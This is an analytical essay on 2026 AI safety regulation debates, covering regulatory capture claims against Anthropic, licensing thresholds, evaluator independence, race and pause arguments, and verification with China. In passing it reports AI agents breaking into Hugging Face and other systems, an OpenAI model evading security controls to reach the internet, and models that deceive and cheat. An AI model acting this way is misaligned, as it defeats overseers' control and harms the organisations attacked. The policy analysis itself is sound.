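In the October blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the charge of bad faith by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to get more priority.

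The survey makes it hard to argue that AI companies invented the fear, because so many people with nothing to sell share it. But it can't show that the fear is justified, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The results Alexander quotes also don't show whether these researchers would support licensing or compulsory tests.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger of AI. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak out. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

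Alexander's best evidence is Amodei's history. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He can't have adopted these views to protect a company he founded years later.

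But Sacks mainly accuses Anthropic of exaggerating. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still overstate how soon the danger will arrive, or how much his preferred law would help, without noticing that the error suits his company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to set the rules. Karpf thinks nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Alexander calls the regulatory capture story "clearly false". His evidence refutes the idea that the warnings are a pretence, but it has little bearing on who would gain from the rules.

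### Who could afford the rules?

Many costs of complying with a rule are similar for small and large companies. Suppose tests, lawyers and reports cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article, compares the danger of shutting out competitors with that of drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market.

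Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Their thresholds look like this beside the ones Anthropic proposed in June 2026:

| | Operations used in training | Size of company | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
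| **California, SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Meta called the signed law a positive step. |
| **New York, RAISE Act as amended** | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when the governor signed it, and both also wanted a federal law. |
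| **Anthropic's June 2026 framework** | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Anthropic's own proposal. |

A ten-person start-up that builds on someone else's model falls outside all three. For a company that reaches $500 million in revenue, the $5 million in the example would be 1 percent of revenue, which is a burden but would hardly keep it from competing. The state laws therefore do little to keep small firms out. If incumbents had seen SB 53 as protection from competitors, OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for another way to comply.

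Sacks has a better case on the computing threshold. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks wrote, in a post reproduced by the conservative site Hot Air, that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations. Today's frontier models take about 10²⁷, so the definition would cover models trained with as little as 1 percent of that computing power.

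A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The computing threshold alone would therefore cover companies far from the frontier, but the June framework would exempt them until they also crossed one of the financial thresholds. If the sample legislation contains the same exemption, it is much narrower than Sacks's comparison suggests. If it doesn't, it conflicts with Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

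Zvi argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, said it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's model. Provisions like these would serve Anthropic's interests by weakening the rules on its own products, not by shutting out start-ups. In November, however, Amodei opposed broad preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own rules.

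Supporters of open weights also worry that officials could change a threshold later. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, they raised this worry about the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The worry is reasonable, but a threshold that nobody can change goes out of date, as the 10²⁵ threshold has. Congress could let the regulator raise the threshold and keep the power to lower it for itself.

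Exempting small companies doesn't help a large one that wants to publish the weights of its best model. It could afford the safety tests but would have trouble passing them, because anyone with the weights could remove the model's safeguards.

### Who would choose the evaluators?

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Critics say the likely evaluators have ties to Anthropic. Their main example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei. The magazine also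 says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

These ties would be a good reason to keep METR from being the only evaluator, particularly at Anthropic's competitors, where its staff would see trade secrets. They don't show that METR has treated Anthropic leniently. Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors or its associates directly control the institutions that would do the evaluations, but a past grant and a marriage don't establish that. It also claims that the plan would necessarily rely on these institutions, though in its own summary Amodei says evaluators could come directly from the government.

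The Accenture contract is the more ordinary problem, and perhaps the larger one. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason not to upset it, even if nobody at the firm has personal ties to the Amodeis. A regulator could collect fees from all the laboratories, choose the evaluator for each, and change it every few years. It would also have to publish financial and family connections. The obstacle is a shortage of qualified people, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust". A law that required licensed evaluators before more of them existed would give METR and a few others a great deal of power, whatever their motives.

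Karpf makes the opposite criticism, that the plan is too weak. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while Anthropic's voluntary arrangement has none. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but fears that companies could technically meet its requirements with tests and reports that change nothing. Rules this weak might place little burden on the largest companies while still letting them claim official approval.

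### Does warning people pay?

An AI company could profit from warning that its technology is dangerous in two ways. The warning might advertise the product, since buyers may assume that a model capable of threatening humanity can also do office work. Or it might lead to rules that hurt competitors, and investors would then value the company's shares more highly.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how investors see the two kinds of model. Björkegren studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 24 closed and 23 open, and followed the yields on long-term US government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Because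 many of these periods overlapped, Björkegren also used a regression that separated the effects of neighbouring releases from one another and from the general trend. The difference was slightly larger in this regression.

The response of bond yields didn't clearly depend on how good the model was or, among open models, on whether a Chinese company had made it. Investors may therefore expect open and closed AI to have different effects on the economy, possibly because different people would profit. But bond yields can't show which companies would profit. Share prices would be a better guide. Björkegren found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to rely on. He also assumes that open and closed releases don't systematically come at different moments in the bond market. And he studied releases, so his results can't show whether a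 warning raises a company's value.

Anthropic's share price can't show much yet either, because the company joined the stock market only on 19 November 2026. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post scornful of Anthropic, admits that this proves little, since index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors also already knew about the training delay, which Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus in October as something that might reduce its revenue.

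Acting on a warning can be expensive. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Only Anthropic can judge how much that was worth. A longer delay would cost more, because the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If warnings bring in money, the most profitable course would be to issue them and continue at nearly full speed. Karpf suspects something close to this, and longer delays would be evidence against that suspicion.

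### What Nvidia and Microsoft gain from open weights

The companies that promote open weights also have a commercial interest in them. Björkegren cites research finding that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of equal ability. People use cheaper models more, which increases demand for the chips Nvidia sells and the servers Microsoft rents out.

Nvidia also sells to the closed laboratories, but relying on a few giant customers is risky because they can design their own chips. Anthropic already has a team doing so, according to Calvin's list of complaints about the company. The thousands of smaller businesses that run open models can't do this. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so it also controls the main site where people download those models. Microsoft's position is more mixed, because it can host a published model without depending on the developer's service, but it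 also owns a large stake in OpenAI and profits when closed models sell.

Yandle's story also fits the supporters of open weights. Howard and the academics who need weights for their research are the Baptists, and Nvidia and Microsoft are the bootleggers. The companies' financial interest doesn't make the arguments in the open-weights letter wrong, any more than Anthropic's makes its fears about biology wrong. If anything, the financial link is more direct here than in Anthropic's case, because Nvidia gains from wider use of AI even if regulators do nothing.

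Unlike a licensing rule, freedom to publish doesn't legally exclude any competitor. But it can leave other people to bear the harm. If criminals use a published model to attack a hospital, the company that sold the chips is unlikely to have to pay for the damage. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a definition of regulatory capture that covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep rivals out. The 17 experts they interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

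### Telling a safety rule from a protective one

Lawmakers could ask how a proposed rule would affect a safe model from a newcomer and a dangerous one from an incumbent. A safety rule should allow the safe model at a price the newcomer can afford, and block the dangerous one. If the incumbent can get its model approved by hiring enough lawyers while the newcomer waits months for an appointment, the rule protects the incumbent's market share, even if everyone who drafted it was worried about pandemics.

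Whether safety rules shut out competitors depends on details that rarely appear in manifestos. Public laboratories could run the tests for a fee that rises with the developer's revenue, and the law could set a deadline for decisions so that Sacks's queue can't form. The regulator could keep the test questions secret, but it would have to publish the level of danger that blocks a release and explain how it would judge a model whose safeguards users can remove, so that an open developer could learn before training whether it had any chance of passing.

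What companies get in return for accepting a rule also matters. Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In his November essay, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Sacks and Amodei both want companies to remain liable, and the text of a bill would show whether Anthropic's lobbyists also want this.

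Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a new federal agency to enforce safety testing together with rules on competition and data. The agency could block a dangerous model and also act against a laboratory or cloud company that used its size to keep rivals out. But the largest firms would have a single agency to lobby, so it would need its own technical staff and funding that didn't come from the companies it supervised.

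## Would slowing down hand the lead to others?

Even a law that applied equally to every American company would not bind companies in China, and one laboratory's promise to slow down doesn't bind its competitors. Opponents of a slowdown therefore make the race argument, which holds that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones or rival states will take the lead and the world will be in more danger.

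The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He imagined safety advocates shaming AI companies as climate activists shame oil companies. Shaming would do the most harm to the companies most sensitive to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. Salesforce never became a frontier developer, and American laboratories now worry most about Chinese competitors. The argument still works with the names changed, but it is hard to predict who would take the lead.

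Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind. The usual solution is an agreement that each side can verify.

The dilemma exists only if racing is better for each racer. In the draft paper *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that it isn't, even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They think advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. For example, being first to develop superintelligence is worth nothing if the developer can't control it.

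It also has to matter who gets there first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that America doesn't base its car policy on beating China in a "car race". He thinks AI could be different because an uncontrolled system might destroy humanity once it passed some level of ability, so developers who care about safety would want to reach that level before developers who don't. The same danger makes other people want a pause.

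### Laboratories that warn and keep building

Pause advocates are outraged that a company would describe such a danger and keep building AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called one safety researcher a sellout for joining Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

Amodei's defence is what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

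Zvi objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. If the race to the top also works from second place, as Amodei says it does to some extent, Anthropic doesn't have to lead. That is a better criticism than Elmore's, because it would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. Nobody has measured whether the safety practices that competitors copy make up for the extra speed. The best example for Amodei's side came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. But by then both companies had let AI agents break into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI had its own reasons to make that promise.

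### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose a laboratory is four months, or about 17 weeks, ahead of its closest rival. It delays its next model by six weeks while the rival continues at the same speed. The lead falls to 11 weeks, a loss of about a third, and three such delays would eliminate it.

In November Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size, so the delay sets Anthropic back more against its American rivals than against China.

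A delay hurts the leader more if a follower is already catching up. The assumed lead in the table equals 17 weeks of the leader's progress.

| Follower's speed | Time to catch up without a delay | Time to catch up if the leader stops for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the leader's** | Never | Never, but the lead shrinks to 11 weeks |
| **25 percent faster** | 68 weeks | 44 weeks |
| **50 percent faster** | 34 weeks | 22 weeks |

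Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to four months behind the best closed ones since late 2025, so the top row is closest to recent experience. Even at that pace, the leaders could pause for only a limited time before anyone could download a model as good as theirs.

Some people who want a pause also object to open release because it helps trailing developers catch up. A company two years behind the leader would normally have to make up two years of work, but if it can download a model that is only four months behind, it can start from there. Each release therefore adds to the number of developers who could overtake a laboratory that has stopped, and an agreement to pause would have to cover all of them. An agreement among three or four closed laboratories would be much easier to negotiate.

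The assumption of constant speed could be wrong in either direction. Followers that distil the leader's models would have less to copy if the leader slowed down, so they would probably slow down too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its delay. The lost time may therefore come to less than six weeks. On the other hand, a laboratory that uses its newest model to develop the next one also loses that help when it delays. According to Business Standard, METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was assisting in development.

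Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI paused some of its work in September. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. It must have done much of the training earlier, so these releases don't prove that it took advantage of the pause, but they also don't suggest that it slowed down in response.

### From a promise to pause to a request for brakes

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve. Under the new version, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zvi, in *AI #160*, wrote that the company had gone back on previous promises. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic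 might seldom have the lead that a pause requires.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast frontier AI advances. They wrote that society might need to buy time, that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Many opponents treated the letter as a call to slow down, which is more than the signatories asked for.

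In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi defends this wording because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it far too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this way about its safety. Soares is right that a government could do everything the letter asked without slowing anything. But a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, so even people who want an immediate halt need the tools the letter requested.

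Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

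These pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger it had not yet experienced, because a company that has lost control of its agents also has legal and commercial reasons to stop.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

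He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.

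His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He didn't want to halt training. The agreement between companies would need government support, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

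The essay of 30 November turned this into proposals for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit independent evaluators.
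- A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't say what those thresholds should be, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

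The waiting period, the most original part, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If a laboratory finished a much stronger model every 120 days and used each one to help build the next, a 90-day wait would leave only 30 days of that help before the successor was ready. If AI assistance later shortened the cycle to 60 days, each model would be replaced before its wait ended, and the laboratory would always be working with an older one. Researchers would have time to study each model, but development would continue. A laboratory could argue that a model was not "much more capable" than the last, so the rule depends on who makes that decision.

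Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. In the 120-day example, this would still leave 106 days of help, so it would do little to slow the cycle. The company also delayed its next model's main training run from November to January and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that it will last longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. In this case Anthropic did more than its February policy seemed to require. But Amodei presents these steps as experiments, so the company can drop them.

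### OpenAI's limits, and who would enforce them

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

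Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about eight. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

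The proposals differ most in who could make a company comply:

| | What it would slow | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **"Pacing the Frontier," July** | Nothing yet | Nobody yet. The US government would support an international effort to develop the tools. |
| **OpenAI's pauses, August and September** | Some work on OpenAI's own models | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November** | Anthropic's next model, and the use of new models to improve later ones | Anthropic |
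| **Amodei's proposed law, November** | Unsafe frontier models, and the use of new models to build successors | Regulators, with power to block training, internal use or release |
| **Altman and Brockman's limits, November** | Models beyond agreed capability thresholds | Laboratories, by agreement. The essay names no outside inspector and no penalty. |

Only Amodei's law would answer the race argument inside the United States, because it would force every frontier company there to slow down. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. A voluntary agreement without inspections would leave them with the same problem.

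Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Common Dreams reports. Amodei was also asking for a law, but one that would let companies keep working towards the systems Casar wants to ban.

### Should one company stop if the others won't?

In October 2026 Alexander returned to the race argument in a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop working on it whatever their competitors do. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi quotes the definition and summarises the argument before criticising it.

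Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he doubts it will happen and wants to be ready for Plan C, in which the race continues. Under Plan C, companies that take the danger seriously would use temporary fixes to keep their systems under control until AI could do most of the safety research. If those companies stopped on their own, Plan C would depend on people who care less about the danger. So he favors campaigning for the pause while careful companies stay in the race.

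Invented numbers help to show where people disagree. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it happens. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 70 percent if careful companies still lead and 50 percent if they have stopped. Staying in the race then gives an overall survival chance of 75 percent. Stopping would improve on that only if it raised the chance of a global pause from 20 percent to more than about 56 percent, which seems a lot to expect.

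Now suppose that the chance of surviving without a pause is only 10 percent with careful companies in the lead and 5 percent without them. Stopping would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a pause from 20 to 25 percent. So the choice depends mostly on how likely survival is without a pause.

Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and thinks an exceptionally well-executed version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. He got the second figure by roughly halving the 25 percent risk, so it is an impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Habryka has the stronger case, because researchers don't yet know what a solution would require, let alone how long it would take.

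Zvi agrees with Alexander that people should work for a pause and prepare for failure. But he thinks few people hold pure SURA, and he expects moderate versions of unilateral stopping to raise awareness without ruining the fallback. He rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harmful thing anyway. That excuse also leaves out the effect of racing on other companies, since each one that stays in makes the others hurry and gives everyone less time.

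*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared causing human extinction, governments would find it hard to keep treating the danger as hype. That is plausible, and a closure would be far more convincing than another essay. But a company can only close once, and if governments did nothing, it would have given up its influence over how everyone else built AI.

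A delay is a less risky way to test whether others will follow, since a company can end it if they don't. In their essay, Altman and Brockman mentioned OpenAI's pause in September but announced no new one to match Anthropic's.

### Could anyone check on China?

Opponents of a pause often respond to a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. Alexander mocks this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. His supporter of a pause suggests that America and China could monitor each other's data centres, and says this would be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring. The two countries could build the monitoring system first, then agree on a danger that would trigger the pause and on the conditions for ending it. People could keep using existing chatbots. The supporter also claims that "the math mostly works out", but the dialogue doesn't show the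 calculation.

Letting existing services run makes inspection harder. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector who counts chips and measures electricity can tell that a data centre is busy but not what it is doing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to spot because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does in normal use. To tell training from normal use, inspectors might need to see a company's software or records, which would expose trade secrets and perhaps military work. MIRI's proposal to register every large cluster would help inspectors count chips, but they would still need some way to see what the registered chips were doing.

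Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch the training itself. He calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. It could work between American companies that agree to it or are legally required to accept it. Extending it to China would require China to let foreigners, or inspectors whom foreigners trust, into its laboratories, and the secret military project that Amodei fears most would be the least likely to admit them.

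The methods are still at an early stage. In October, Zvi's *AI #189* mentioned a prize of $5 million to $20 million for ways to help laboratories inspect each other. Setting the limit is also an unsolved problem. Zvi reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, favours a cap on the rate of progress but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September plan. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel gives them some practice in sharing information about AI but doesn't let either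 side inspect the other.

The Chinese suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wants both cooperation and tighter export controls. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that in November he backed three bills to track Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. He also wants to limit China's remote use of data centres in other countries. These controls fit his plan to slow down, because a larger American lead would make a six-week or six-month delay less risky, but they also give Beijing a reason to see the whole plan as a way of keeping China behind.

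Tracking chips could serve both purposes, since inspectors would need to know where the chips are before they could verify a pause. The two governments could start with a small trial in which each declares one large training run and lets the other's inspectors try to confirm how much computing power it used. The trial would not require an agreement to slow anything down, and it would show whether inspectors could confirm the amount without seeing the model's weights.

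## Alliances from the pause letter to the California veto, 2023–2024

The arguments about who would slow down first, and who would verify it, reached the wider public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The alliances that formed around the letter didn't last long. By September 2024, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, people who had signed the same warning about extinction were lobbying against each other.

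### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every important developer, and to be imposed by governments if the laboratories didn't arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, so that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI. It said little about open weights beyond asking for a way to trace leaked models.

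More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Emad Mostaque also signed, although his company, Stability AI, was known for an image generator that anyone could download. He had no model near GPT-4's level, so the pause would have restricted him little. Musk, who launched his own laboratory, xAI, a few months later, would have gained time to catch up. Both men may have been sincere, but a limit set at the leader's current level is easiest to accept for people who are behind it.

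OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not accept the call for a pause. At an MIT event in April, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Gizmodo reported that he favoured caution and rising safety standards but said the letter wasn't the best way to get them. He was right about the missing detail, because the signatories never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training secret, so outsiders could not have known where the limit was.

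Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. A six-month pause might therefore have disrupted the company's work little at first, though signing would also have meant endorsing outside audits and a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't act. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, guessed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that laboratory heads would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Amodei, who did not sign either, later gave a different reason, that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach safety researchers much.

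Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite halt. No laboratory paused.

### Why researchers on present harms attacked it

Some of the angriest critics were people whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. All four replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

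They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated the products' abilities and shifted responsibility from companies to software. They were concerned about harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few firms were gaining power. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products produced.

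In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

DAIR claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That goes too far, since the liability rules it proposed would help people whom existing products had hurt. But DAIR was right about the letter's main demand, the pause. The organisers said it would not apply to systems already on the market, so it would have done nothing for an artist whose work a company had taken without permission. The organisers replied that people can worry about present and future harms at once, and pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act.

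The two groups could have campaigned together for auditing, watermarks and liability, but each thought the other's reasons for regulation led governments to focus on the wrong problem.

### A sentence that laboratory heads could sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The centre pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak were also missing.

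Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, explained that people lose the main message of a longer text and find small details to object to. The short version let Altman sign without stopping any work, and let Bengio sign without giving up his demand for a pause. People who wanted to license developers and people who wanted a treaty could agree on it because neither had to mention their preferred policy. By leaving out the pause, the organisers got the heads of three leading laboratories to say publicly that their own technology might kill everyone. Politicians found that much harder to dismiss than a warning from outsiders.

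Meyer thought the lack of detail attracted Altman and Anthropic's leaders, since the text played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do later. Meyer described the text well, but that doesn't establish why they signed, and Amodei had been discussing the danger since 2013. Bender again objected that people should worry about the harm companies were doing now. The greater weakness was that signing didn't show which law a signatory would support, as California's legislature found out a year later.

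### The open-weight side organises

In May 2023 Altman told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. Three weeks later, in June, the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. They accepted that outsiders can find flaws in an open model, and that a few companies might dominate AI without open-source competition. But they thought that, for the time being, developers could update and control closed models more effectively.

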